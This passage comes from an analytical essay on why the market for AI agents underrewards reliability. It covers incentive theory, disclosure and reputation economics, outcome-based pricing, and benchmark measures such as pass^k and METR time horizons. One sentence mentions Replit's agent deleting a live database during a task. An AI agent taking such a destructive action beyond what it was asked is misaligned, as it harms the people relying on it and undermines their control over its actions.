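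In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker divides limited attention among the parts of a job, so stronger rewards for one part draw effort away from the others. They show that the harder one part is to measure, the weaker the rewards for the others should be. It can even be best to pay a fixed wage and ignore a good measure of output.

A vendor's managers face a similar choice when they divide engineers between adding new abilities and making the agent more dependable. A new ability can go into the next demonstration and onto the list of features, but if the engineers cut the agent's failure rate from 3% to 1%, a prospective customer will probably see no difference. Suppose a vendor has 50 engineers, and the revenue from each kind of work grows with the square root of the number of people doing it, so each extra person adds less. If both kinds of work pay equally well, the most profitable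 split is 25 and 25. If dependability pays the same as before but new abilities pay twice as much, the best split is 40 on new abilities and 10 on dependability. If new abilities pay three times as much, it is 45 and 5.

This can happen without anyone lying or being fooled. Buyers may know that vendors neglect reliability and still have no way to pay more for it, because they can't tell which vendors have improved.

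An employer can fix the problem by weakening the rewards for easily measured work or, as Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend, by putting easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another. A vendor could set up a separate reliability team whose pay doesn't depend on product launches. That team could focus on reliability, but its budget would still depend on what managers think will sell. And no single buyer can weaken the rewards across the whole market, because it can't lower what other buyers pay for new abilities.

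This argument applies to agents only to the extent that work on ability competes with work on reliability. A better underlying model can do more and may also make fewer mistakes, so improving it can help with both. Reliability improved slowly in Rabanser and colleagues' tests, which is consistent with gains in ability carrying over only partly, although reliability might just be harder to improve. A vendor with plenty of money can also hire more engineers instead of moving them from one kind of work to the other. The example gives us a reason to expect too little work on reliability, but we can't use it to estimate the shortfall.

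The multitask argument also suggests a risk in measuring only part of reliability. If buyers began to compare agents by how consistently they repeat a task, vendors would have a reason to work on consistency. Vendors might move some engineers to that work from limiting the damage when an agent fails, which buyers would still find hard to see.

### Why good vendors don't simply publish their results

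A reliable vendor could publish test results that buyers can check, and buyers could then infer that vendors that publish nothing are less reliable. Economists call this the unravelling argument. It is a serious challenge to the information explanation because it implies that vendors will reveal hidden quality without government help.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a box that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller may keep quiet about the number but may not lie. A seller with three apples could say "at least three" and get a better price than by saying nothing, so a buyer who hears nothing should assume the box is empty. By the same reasoning, "at least six" must mean exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". The argument works even if there is only one seller.

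Suppose many vendors sell agents whose success rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and buyers at first assume that a vendor that publishes nothing has an average agent, at 50%. Every vendor above 50% then gains by publishing. The vendors that still publish nothing now average 25%, so those between 25% and 50% publish too. This continues until only the worst vendor has nothing to gain. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a salesperson who can hide facts but not misstate them. The buyer's best policy is "extreme skepticism", and the salesperson's best response is to reveal everything.

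Autor (2004), in *Private Information, Adverse Selection and Market Failure*, describes this result as roughly the inverse of the lemons market. In a lemons market, sellers have no cheap, credible way to prove quality, so bad products lower the price of good ones. When sellers do have such a way, good products lower the price of bad ones instead. In the earlier example, reliable vendors would prove their quality and charge up to 100, and the overclaimers would get 20.

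Agent vendors publish little about reliability. Either nearly all of them have bad results to hide, or the conditions for unravelling, in which sellers disclose quality voluntarily, don't hold. Sellers in other markets also fail to disclose. In *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, Dranove and Jin (2010) review research on many markets, and the first theoretical question they address is why this voluntary disclosure doesn't happen.

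One condition is that an outsider can check the seller's statement, as with the weight of a diamond. Grossman's example of a statement that can't be checked is a doctor's claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world", because nobody can say exactly what "best" means. "Autonomous" and "reliable" have the same problem unless the vendor specifies the tasks, the conditions and the number of runs. Even a precise figure, such as ServiceNow's 91% of cases resolved "without reassignment", may measure the wrong thing, and a rival could choose a different measure that makes its own product look better. Grossman adds that buyers can ask for the facts they need if only a few specific ones matter, but not if quality is so vague that they have no idea what to ask.

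The problem is worse when a product has several kinds of quality. *Strategic Information Disclosure* (Hotz and Xiao, 2006) shows that if buyers also want different things, a company may prefer to hide its quality even when disclosure is free, whether that quality is high or low. Agents fit this description because reliability has at least four parts, and a buyer of a brainstorming tool cares much less about consistency than a buyer of an agent that makes payments.

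Proof also has to be cheap. If proving quality costs more than the difference in value between the best product and the worst, Grossman finds that the lemons problem returns unless sellers can signal quality another way, such as with a warranty. Long (2023), in *The Market for Lemons and the Regulator's Signalling Problem*, works out what happens at lower costs, for cars whose quality is spread evenly from worthless to perfect. If a certificate costs a tenth of what a perfect car is worth, sellers of the worst fifth of cars don't buy one. At a quarter, sellers of the worst half don't, and above half, nobody does.

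Long also shows that a certifier can profit from issuing inaccurate certificates. If some certificates show a random grade, sellers of poor cars will pay for the chance of a high one. In the model, the certifier's profit can rise to almost four times what it would earn from accurate certificates, while buyers and sellers together are worse off. Buyers have reason to keep this in mind if a vendor pays for its own evaluation.

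But moderate testing costs can't explain why good vendors stay silent. In Long's model, sellers of the worst cars don't get certificates, while sellers of the best cars pay for them because they have the most to gain. A large vendor can also spread the cost of one evaluation over thousands of customers. So if the leading vendors' agents are dependable, the information explanation needs some of the other conditions to fail as well.

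Buyers have to notice when a vendor publishes no results and hold it against the vendor. Suppose half of them instead treat every silent vendor as average, while the other half correctly work out how good the silent vendors are. If the price settles midway between what the two groups would pay, the worst third of vendors do better by publishing nothing. Even a careful buyer has limited time. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only some of the facts, and shows that the salesperson will present the most favourable ones. If a vendor has results for twenty tasks and the customer has time for three, the vendor would show its best three. The customer can infer that the other seventeen are no better than the worst of those three, but not how bad they are.

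Milgrom's argument for full disclosure also assumes that the buyer can detect when the salesperson is holding something back, so the vendor must know its own results and buyers must know that it does. An agent vendor may not know how its product performs on a particular customer's invoices. Since buyers can't distinguish a vendor that never ran the test from one that withheld the result, a vendor's silence is weaker evidence of a bad agent than an apple seller's silence is of an empty box. This gives vendors some reason not to run tests whose results might embarrass them.

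Finally, quality has to stay the same long enough for the proof to be useful. Mittal points out that a provider can replace the model inside an agent without changing the advertisement. The new model may well be better, but the buyer won't know without testing again. If each type of task takes 299 runs to test, a vendor that updates its model monthly would need almost 3,600 runs a year to keep a single claim current. Mittal proposes that published reliability figures expire after a set period, or as soon as the model changes. That would stop vendors from advertising old results for a new product, but it would also make them pay for the test again after every update.

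## The case that the market already rewards the right things

Defenders of the market argue that buyers don't have to test an agent thoroughly before paying for it, because they can cancel if it performs poorly. Since vendors need repeat business, the argument goes, they eventually have to deliver what they advertise. Defenders also argue that an agent that attempts many jobs and sometimes fails may be worth more to buyers than one that does a single job perfectly. If so, a vendor that puts breadth before reliability is giving customers what they would choose even with full information.

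### Reputation as a bond

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, argued that the profit on future sales can keep sellers honest even if no court enforces their promises. A seller who passes off poor goods as good ones makes a quick gain and then loses the customers who find out. This deters cheating only if honest sellers earn more than their costs, because a seller who only breaks even loses no profit when customers leave.

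If the costs in the lemons example are yearly, a reliable agent costs 70 a year to supply and an overclaimed one costs 10. A vendor that secretly supplies the worse agent at the better one's price saves 60. If reliable agents sell for 80, an honest vendor earns a margin of 10 a year, and at 10% interest a permanent income of 10 a year is worth 100 today. Cheating gains the vendor 60 but loses it 100, so it doesn't pay. The future margin works like a bond that the vendor forfeits if it breaks its promise. Klein and Leffler compare the extra that buyers pay to "protection money".

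An offer can therefore be too cheap to trust. At a price of 75, the future margin is worth only 50, so the vendor would gain more by cheating. Buyers seldom know a vendor's costs, but Klein and Leffler argue that buyers can look at what the vendor has spent on things it couldn't resell, such as an ornate shop sign or an advertising campaign. On this view, the $2 million that Artisan says it spent on billboards was evidence of good faith regardless of what was on them, since a vendor would need satisfied customers to earn the money back. This evidence is weak if a campaign earns back its cost before customers find out how good the product is.

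Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, the working paper behind a 1983 article, extends the argument to new vendors. Buyers don't trust a new vendor yet, so it has to sell a good product at a bad product's price until they learn that the product is good. In Shapiro's model, the good product then sells for p = c + r(c − c₀), where c is the cost of the good product, c₀ the cost of the worst one on sale, and r the interest rate over the time between purchases. With the figures above, the price is 76. A new vendor loses 60 in its first year, and the margin of 6 a year afterwards exactly repays that loss.

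Vendors often sell agents by the month or by the case, which helps the market's defenders. At the same annual interest rate, a customer who can leave every month needs to pay only about 0.5 a year above cost to keep the vendor honest, compared with 6 for a customer who decides once a year.

### Failures that don't reach the vendor's reputation

Klein and Leffler assume that when a seller cheats one customer, all the others hear about it at once. If buyers detect the failure only 30% of the time, a vendor with 100 to lose faces an expected loss of 30, which is less than the 60 it gains by cheating. A margin of 20 would keep the vendor honest, but it would bring the reliable agent's price to 90. The buyer, who values that agent at 100, would come out 10 ahead, the same as from paying an honest vendor 10 for the agent worth 20. At detection rates below 30%, no price both keeps the vendor honest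 and makes the reliable agent the better purchase. Shapiro gives safety features as an example of qualities that buyers find hard to judge even after purchase.

Buyers notice frequent small errors quickly. If a help-desk agent misreads one question in ten, its owner will hear about it within days. *Reputation and Product Quality* (Rogerson, 1983) shows that reputation can still favour good firms when customers judge quality imperfectly after use, because those firms lose fewer customers and gain more through recommendations.

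Rare disasters are less likely to damage a vendor's reputation, because buyers may not find out whose product failed. A customer who gives 200 jobs a year to the agent in the earlier example, which deletes a database once in every 2,000 jobs, has less than a one in ten chance of seeing this happen in the first year. Across 1,000 such customers it would happen about 100 times a year, which is enough to ruin the vendor if those customers talk to each other. But a company that has just lost its records may prefer to keep quiet, and if it does complain, it may not know whether to blame the vendor or the developer of the model inside the agent.

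The bond also shrinks if the vendor might close. Suppose a startup has a 30% chance of closing each year. Its future margin of 10 a year is then worth about 17.5 today instead of 100, far less than the 60 it could gain by cheating. Klein and Leffler show that if everyone knew when a vendor would close, no margin would be large enough to prevent cheating. Buyers would expect the vendor to cheat in its last period and would refuse to pay extra then. The vendor would therefore have nothing to lose by cheating in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period.

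Expected growth raises the value of a vendor's margin. If buyers expect the margin to rise by 5% a year from 10, it is worth 200. A founder who plans to sell the company also has a reason to protect its reputation, because the acquirer is partly paying for it. The worry about short-lived vendors therefore applies mainly to those that expect to shut down with nothing to sell.

A buyer who needs an agent only once, for example to move old records into a new system, has no later purchases to withhold and can punish the vendor only by warning others. Regular customers judge a vendor by last month's work, but the vendor may have replaced the model since then without telling them. Even an honest vendor can make its agent worse this way without noticing. Shapiro (1982) argues in *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation* that reputation generally works imperfectly because it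 rewards good quality only after a delay.

### Warranties and payment by result

A warranty can protect even a buyer who will never buy again. If a vendor promises $200 for every case its agent gets wrong, the promise costs an average of $2 a case at a 1% failure rate and $20 at a 10% failure rate. At a price of $5 a case, a vendor with the lower failure rate has $3 left to cover its other costs, while one with the higher rate loses $15, so an unreliable vendor couldn't afford to make the same promise.

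Klein and Leffler point out that such promises are expensive to write and enforce. The parties have to agree on what counts as a failure, and someone has to prove that one occurred. Cover is also usually partial. Shapiro gives the example of a washing machine that is guaranteed for one year but that its owner expects to last ten. An agent vendor has another reason to limit what it promises, because some failures are the customer's fault. If a shop gives its agent an out-of-date refund policy, a vendor that pays for every wrong refund is covering losses caused by the shop's carelessness.

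Outcome-based pricing, where the buyer pays for each completed result, is a milder version of the same idea. The vendor earns nothing from a failure but doesn't compensate the buyer for it. This pricing has become common in customer service, where cases are short and numerous. Zendesk, which sells customer-service software, launched its scheme in August 2024. IDC's *Zendesk's Outcome-Based Pricing for AI Agents* gives a 2025 starting price of $1.50 for each case an agent resolves. In May 2026 Zendesk tied its charges to verified resolutions and, as TechRadar's *Stop thinking of agents as software* reports, encouraged buyers to think of agents as "a unit of labor".

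Salesforce, best known for software that keeps track of customers, charges for its Agentforce agents in several ways. Salesforce's *Agentforce Pricing* lists a charge of $2 per conversation and another based on credits. When Salesforce introduced the credits, it priced one action, such as updating a customer's record, at ten cents (Salesforce, 2025). By September 2026 it also had a charge of $2 per resolution. *Salesforce Agentforce Pricing in 2026* (Srivastava, 2026) says this charge applies only if the agent fully resolves the issue. Salesforce Ben, a news site about the company's products, calls this succession of schemes "something of an experiment".

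| Scheme | Price | What the vendor earns if the agent fails |
|---|---|---|
| Fin, per outcome | $0.99 | Nothing, if the customer asks for more help |
| Zendesk, per resolution | from $1.50 (2025) | Nothing |
| Agentforce, per resolution | $2 | Nothing |
| Agentforce, per conversation | $2 | $2 |
| Agentforce, per action | $0.10 | Ten cents for each action the agent took |

Of these pricing schemes, only payment per resolution earns the vendor more when the agent succeeds more often. If a buyer pays $2 per conversation and the agent resolves half of them, the buyer spends $4 for each resolved case. Under per-action pricing, an agent that takes six actions on a job that needs three doubles its vendor's revenue from that job.

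Fin, a customer-service agent made by the company formerly called Intercom, is the best-documented example. In *From resolutions to outcomes* (2026), the company says that charging per resolution aligned its incentives with its customers', and that by March 2026 Fin resolved an average of 67% of cases, with the rate rising every month. Raising that rate by ten percentage points would bring in another $99 per 1,000 conversations. This is good evidence that a vendor can make money by improving a measured result.

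Charging by result still requires a definition of the result, and Fin's billing rules can count failures as resolutions. A case counts as resolved if the customer says the answer helped, or doesn't respond for 24 hours after Fin's last reply. A frustrated customer who leaves therefore costs the buyer $0.99, unless Fin detects the frustration and passes the case to a person. If the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help, Fin cancels the charge. But if a customer thanks Fin for a wrong answer and acts on it, the case counts as a confirmed resolution.

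Payment per resolution can also reward autonomy over caution. If Fin is unsure and hands the customer to a person, Intercom normally earns nothing. If Fin guesses, and there is a 40% chance that the customer accepts the answer or leaves, Intercom earns about 40 cents on average. In March 2026, Intercom said that some cases, such as disputed transactions, should end with a person's approval, and that its old pricing earned it nothing for the work Fin did beforehand. It now charges $0.99 for a handoff that the buyer has planned, the same as for a resolution, but still earns nothing when Fin asks for help by default. The pricing alone therefore favours guessing, although there is no evidence that Intercom trained Fin to guess, and a vendor that did so would risk losing customers.

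A bigger limit is that the penalty for failure is small. A vendor paid $1 per resolved case loses $1 on a failure that may cost the buyer $200. In 1,000 cases with 20 such failures, the buyer loses $4,000 and the vendor $20. Spending $500 to prevent them would be worthwhile for the buyer but not for the vendor, unless the failures also drive customers away. Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Zendesk Bets on Autonomous AI Agents & Outcome Pricing*, counts agent reliability among the risks of Zendesk's strategy. That is reasonable, since the vendor now loses income when its agents fail, though it loses little on each failure.

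### Salesforce and the return of fixed rules

Salesforce's experience with Agentforce is probably the best evidence that the market corrects itself. In 2025 the company promised "limitless digital labor capacity", and its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said its agents were about 93% accurate. But in December 2025 The Information reported that executives were telling customers that Agentforce sometimes worked better when it relied less on large language models.

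Sanjna Parulekar, a senior marketing executive at Salesforce, said the company had been more confident in large language models a year earlier. The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models* attributes the change to models behaving somewhat randomly, ignoring some instructions, and losing track of a task when a user asks about something else. Salesforce was therefore moving parts of Agentforce to fixed rules.

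Fixed rules make an agent more dependable by taking some decisions away from the model. In a refund system, for example, the model could recognize that a customer wants their money back. Ordinary software would then check the date and the amount, and pay only if both were within policy. The model can't skip the check, although it can still misread the customer's message and start the wrong process. Salesforce has a tool for combining models with fixed rules, called Agent Script. One customer, the recruitment company Adecco, has agents that talk freely with job applicants but must follow a set procedure to decide who qualifies.

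Salesforce disputes the claim that it lost trust in language models. Madhav Thattai, chief operating officer of its AI business, told Morgan in *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?* that the company had said from the start that a language model alone was not enough. The model also needs a customer's data, a dependable way to carry out procedures, and tools for monitoring the results. Thattai said that "90% consistency is not okay" in finance or healthcare. Salesforce's *In 2025, AI Grew Up* (2025) described fixed rules as "a step forward" and said that customers had stopped asking what AI could do next and started asking whether it was dependable.

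Both accounts can be true, since Salesforce could have planned all along to surround its models with other software and still have expected too much of the models. It also sells that other software, so it benefits from persuading buyers that a model alone isn't enough. Either way, customers wanted dependability and Salesforce changed the product within about a year, as the market's defenders would predict.

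Agentforce sales grew through the change. In December 2025 they were on course for over $500 million a year. In June 2026 Salesforce (2026) reported annual recurring revenue of $1.2 billion, three times the figure of a year before, and agreed to buy Fin for about $3.6 billion. It is unclear from the revenue figures whether customers were paying for the new rules, for the range of jobs Agentforce could do, or for the convenience of buying from a company they already used. Much of the early revenue also came in while Salesforce was making its boldest claims, so the correction came too late to stop the company from earning money from them.

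Agentforce has also since become harder to follow. *Salesforce drops 'Agentforce' from product names* (Dina, 2026) reports that Salesforce took the name off leading products in September 2026. In December the company stopped publishing Agentforce's revenue, which had passed $1.5 billion a year, and gave investors a count of completed tasks instead (Faisal, 2026, *Salesforce Stops Reporting AI Revenue After Four Quarters*). The count was 7.2 billion for the quarter, up from 4 billion. It measures how much work the agents do, but investors and buyers can't tell from it how much of that work was right.

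### When an imperfect agent is worth using

The defenders' second argument is that buyers can know an agent is unreliable and still be right to buy it. If an agent succeeds with probability p, a success is worth V and a failure costs L, then each task is worth pV − (1 − p)L on average. With a 90% success rate, a success worth $50 and a failure that costs $20, the agent averages $45 per task in gains and $2 in losses, so the buyer gains $43 per task before paying for the agent.

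If a failure costs $2,000, the same agent loses the buyer $155 per task. But if someone can check each result for $10 and catch every failure before it does harm, the buyer gains $35 per task, whatever a failure would have cost.

| Cost of an uncaught failure | Gain per task without checks | Gain per task with a $10 check |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | $43 | $35 |
| $100 | $35 | $35 |
| $450 | $0 | $35 |
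| $2,000 | −$155 | $35 |

A sensible buyer would let the agent work unchecked when failures cost less than $100 and check its work when they cost more. The same unreliable agent can therefore be a good purchase for one company and a disastrous one for another that skips the check.

The same calculation also explains why vendors might favour breadth even when no one is fooled. For the buyer who checks everything, halving the failure rate from 10% to 5% raises the gain per task from $35 to $37.50. Teaching the agent a second job of the same value and frequency gains the buyer another $35. Reliability becomes much more valuable once the buyer can stop checking. If each failure costs $2,000, that happens when the success rate passes 99.5%, so the vendor would first have to cut failures to a twentieth of their current number. Until then, buyers have little reason to pay for the improvement.

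A broad agent also lets buyers discover what it is good at. A company could try one on ten kinds of job and keep it for the six it does well. This works only if the agent fails at the same kinds of job each time.

These figures compare the agent with leaving the work undone. If an employee already does the task at a gain of $30, an unchecked agent that gains $43 adds only $13. The buyer's gain also depends on how many failures the check catches. When each failure costs $2,000, a $10 check that catches 80% of them leaves the buyer with a loss of $5 per task. The check has to catch at least 82.5% for the buyer to break even.

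### Why the argument suits coding agents

This argument works best for programming. A programmer who asks an agent to fix a fault can usually read the proposed change, run the software's automated tests and reject the result before any customer sees it. If the programmer's time costs $60 an hour and the review takes ten minutes, the check costs $10, as in the example. Rejecting a bad change adds little to that cost, because programmers keep earlier versions of their code and can restore them.

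Tests also let programmers make up for an agent's poor reliability by running it more than once. If each attempt succeeds 90% of the time and failures are independent, at least one of two attempts will succeed 99% of the time. The programmer only has to be able to identify a successful one. Similarly, Klein and Leffler noticed that guaranteed quality in ordinary goods is worth less to buyers when they can replace quality with a larger quantity of a cheaper product.

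Coding assistants are widely used despite their errors, which fits this account. Rabanser and colleagues attribute this wide use to human review. It is good evidence that programmers find the tools useful, since they use them constantly and see many of the failures. It is weaker evidence of how much money the tools save, because employers aren't billed separately for the time programmers spend reading and repairing an agent's work.

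Checking gets harder as agents take on more. If an agent rewrites a large part of a program and the review takes an hour, the check costs $60 and the buyer loses $15 on a task worth $50, even if the review catches every mistake. Automated tests are cheaper but cover only the faults that someone thought to test for. Reviewing finished work also can't prevent harm done along the way, as when Replit's agent deleted a live database while it was working.

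Other kinds of work have no quick test. A buyer may have to wait a year to check a market forecast, and a lawyer may have to repeat much of the research to check a legal memo. Buyers of such work can't easily use the check that makes an unreliable coding agent worthwhile, and they are slow to learn which vendors deserve a bad reputation. Even where checking is cheap, a buyer weighs only its own losses. If a failure costs the buyer $20 and a supplier $2,000, the buyer is still $43 ahead without the check and has no financial reason to pay $10 for it.

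## What benchmark scores show about reliability

Buyers would have less reason to pay extra for reliability if agents became more reliable anyway as models improved. A vendor could spend its money on new abilities today, then switch its agent to a newer model next year that also makes it fail less often. Buyers could follow that progress through benchmarks, which are fixed sets of graded tasks. But a benchmark's headline score is usually an average success rate, and two agents with the same average can differ greatly in reliability.

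### Average success, pass@k and pass^k

Researchers who run each task several times can report more than an average success rate. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p and its attempts are independent, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k is pᵏ. A benchmark's score on either measure is the average over its tasks.

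The agents in this table all have an average success rate of 90%.

| Agent | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds 90% of the time on every task | almost 100% | 43% |
| Always succeeds on half the tasks, and 80% of the time on the rest | almost 100% | 58% |
| Always succeeds on nine tasks in ten, and always fails the tenth | 90% | 90% |

A laboratory that ran each task once would expect to give all three agents the same score.

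The right measure depends on whether failed attempts can be discarded. A programmer who can run an agent eight times and keep the version that passes the tests cares about pass@8. If eight customers ask an airline's agent the same question about refunds, all eight need the right answer, so the airline cares about pass^8. Rabanser and colleagues credit pass^k to the 2024 paper that introduced τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service.

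The gap between pass@k and pass^k widens as k grows. If an agent succeeds 60% of the time on every task, and its attempts are independent, it has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts (pass@5) but only an 8% chance of succeeding in all five (pass^5). A vendor could therefore describe the same agent as nearly perfect or nearly useless, depending on which score it reports.

Measuring either one directly takes at least k runs of every task. Suppose an agent passes a task in four runs out of five. Those runs form ten pairs, and both runs succeed in six of them, so the estimate of pass^2 is 60%. Squaring the 80% success rate would give 64%, but this method overestimates pass^2 on average because chance variation between runs inflates the square.

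### The Princeton reliability study

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton divided reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and bounded harm, and tested 15 models on all four. They presented the results at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. The models were released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Six came from OpenAI, five from Anthropic and four from Google.

The Princeton group tested the models on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. The version of GAIA they used has 165 tasks that require an agent to browse the web, handle files and reason through several steps. In τ-bench, an agent talks to simulated airline customers and changes their bookings or refunds them. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so the group used only the other 26.

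Each model attempted every task five times. The researchers turned off deliberate randomness in the models' choice of words where the provider allowed it, leaving smaller causes of variation, such as rounding differences on busy servers. They also had GPT-4o reword each task in five ways, made tools fail with 20% probability, and changed the names and formats of the data the agents received. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence. Another AI model then read the τ-bench conversations and marked any broken rules.

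The study has twelve metrics, all on a scale from 0 to 1. These are the ones that matter most for a buyer.

| Metric | Calculation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | (2p − 1)² for each task, then averaged | Passing a task in four runs of five scores 0.36 |
| Robustness to rewording | Success on reworded tasks divided by success on the originals, up to a maximum of 1 | 72% against 80% scores 0.9 |
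| Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between confidence and success rate | 90% confidence in answers that are right 55% of the time scores 0.65 |
| Discrimination | How often a success had higher confidence than a failure, over all such pairs | 30 of 40 pairs scores 0.75 |
| Brier score | 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and result | 90% confidence in a wrong answer scores 0.19 |
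| Compliance | Share of tasks with no broken rules | 24 tasks of 26 scores 0.92 |

The overall reliability score is the average of a consistency score, a robustness score, and the Brier score for predictability. It rose only slightly over 24 months of new models. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA, perhaps because τ-bench's more structured tasks leave fewer ways to go wrong.

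Calibration is one of the measures that clearly improved. Many older models were badly overconfident, while recent ones, especially Anthropic's Claude models, report confidence much closer to their real success rates. Recent models are less good at discrimination, which means giving wrong answers lower confidence than right ones. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than their predecessors.

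The newest models also broke far fewer rules. On τ-bench, models had to check customers' identities, charge and refund the right amounts, refuse unauthorised changes and resist customers' attempts to talk their way around the airline's policy. Every model's most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Most violations were minor or moderate, but the researchers warn that even a rare serious one can do great damage.

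Consistency hardly improved. Models that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt. They tended to take the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, and their computing use varied widely, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that a larger model knows more ways to solve a problem, so its runs vary more.

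Most models coped well with broken tools and changed data formats but could still fail when someone merely reworded the request. The newest models handle rewording only modestly better. The ratio used to score robustness could also miss some of these failures. An agent still scores a perfect 1 if rewording makes it fail ten tasks it used to pass and pass ten it used to fail.

The study has other limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. Two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do. With 26 tasks in τ-bench, each one is worth almost 4% of the score. The researchers ran each benchmark with only one scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and runs its steps, and a commercial product such as Claude Code might produce different results. The AI model that judged rule-breaking can make mistakes. Vendors who leave randomness on to get better answers may see less consistency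 than the researchers measured. The newest models in the study, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so the results don't establish how consistent today's best models are.

### Time horizons and the choice of threshold

The best-known measure of progress in AI agents combines success rates with the length of tasks. It comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task the model is predicted to complete half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person needs. METR also publishes an 80% horizon. The horizon measures how hard a task is, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in much less time.

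To calculate a model's time horizon, METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. The model then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results in which the log-odds of success fall by a fixed amount each time the task length doubles: ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t, where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, and α and β are constants fitted to the model's results. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the curve reaches those success rates.

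When GPT-5 was released in August 2025, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported that its 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon was 25 minutes. Raising the threshold from 50% to 80% therefore shortened the horizon by a factor of 5.5. The table extends the curve through those two points to higher success rates. Its last column applies the same proportions to a hypothetical model that completes a 40-hour task half the time.

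| Success rate | GPT-5 | Model with a 40-hour horizon at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 h 17 min | 40 h |
| 80% | 25 min | about 7 h |
| 90% | about 9 min | about 2 h 40 min |
| 95% | about 4 min | about 65 min |
| 99% | about 30 seconds | about 9 min |

The horizons for success rates above 80% are extrapolations. METR declines to publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and one flawed task could distort the result. Ord compared two formulas and got 99% horizons that differed twentyfold, which is another reason for caution. Still, a model that can do "a week's work" at one success threshold may be dependable only for jobs of a few minutes at a higher one.

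METR also breaks a 50% success rate down by task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Over six runs, that gives a pass@6 of about 67% and a pass^6 of about 33%. A buyer could learn to avoid the tasks that always fail. The mixed third is harder to manage, because one successful trial would wrongly suggest that the agent can do the job.

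The latest figures are much higher. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's updated measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The article's headline doesn't include a success rate. If the week is a 50% horizon and the ratio between GPT-5's 50% and 80% horizons still holds, the 80% horizon would be about one working day.

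*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates that the strongest models of September 2026 had a time horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate. This figure was extrapolated from a general index of AI capabilities to METR's scale, rather than measured directly, because direct measurement had become difficult. In May, METR had warned that its existing tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

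Estimates of time horizons are less certain than estimates of how fast those horizons grow. METR (2026) reported in a research note that correcting one mistake in its modelling had cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that plausible errors in the human task times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

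The time-horizon scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results on 228 tasks and found that two-minute tasks were almost as hard for AI models as thirty-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. GPT-5's 80% horizon falls within this two-to-thirty-minute range, where a small change in the success rate can change the horizon a lot.

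METR says that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, and expects horizons at higher success rates to do the same. This is the best evidence that better models will also be more reliable. If the gap stays proportional and horizons double every 3.6 months, models will reach 80% success on a given task about nine months after they reach 50%. Extrapolating the curve, they would reach 99% about two and a half years after they reach 50%. A buyer who needs a dependable agent for a two-hour job might therefore get one just by waiting for better models.

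### Benchmark tasks and real work

That wait could be much longer outside a benchmark. METR gives its agents self-contained tasks with clear instructions and results that software can grade. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November 2026, gives data on how agents perform in the company's own research. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), the agents finished 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on models in training but failed 75% of complex jobs that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

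At an 80% success rate, Naam calculates that the 26.7-hour benchmark estimate is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon, which puts the internal figure at about 12 minutes. So OpenAI's agents can do almost half the jobs that take hours, but can do four in five only when the jobs take minutes. Naam also found that the internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than expected from benchmark trends. The comparison has weaknesses, including that the benchmark figure is extrapolated and that employees may have given the agents some impossible tasks.

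Models also fell short in other tests on realistic work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from the daily work of the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. METR's update included tasks that call for judgment, such as designing a new test for AI models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful, although they rated newer models higher than models from a year earlier.

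These results show that benchmark scores overstate how often agents succeed at ordinary work. The results are weaker evidence about consistency, because an agent that finishes 46% of its tasks might fail the same 54% every time.

### How laboratories present scores at launch

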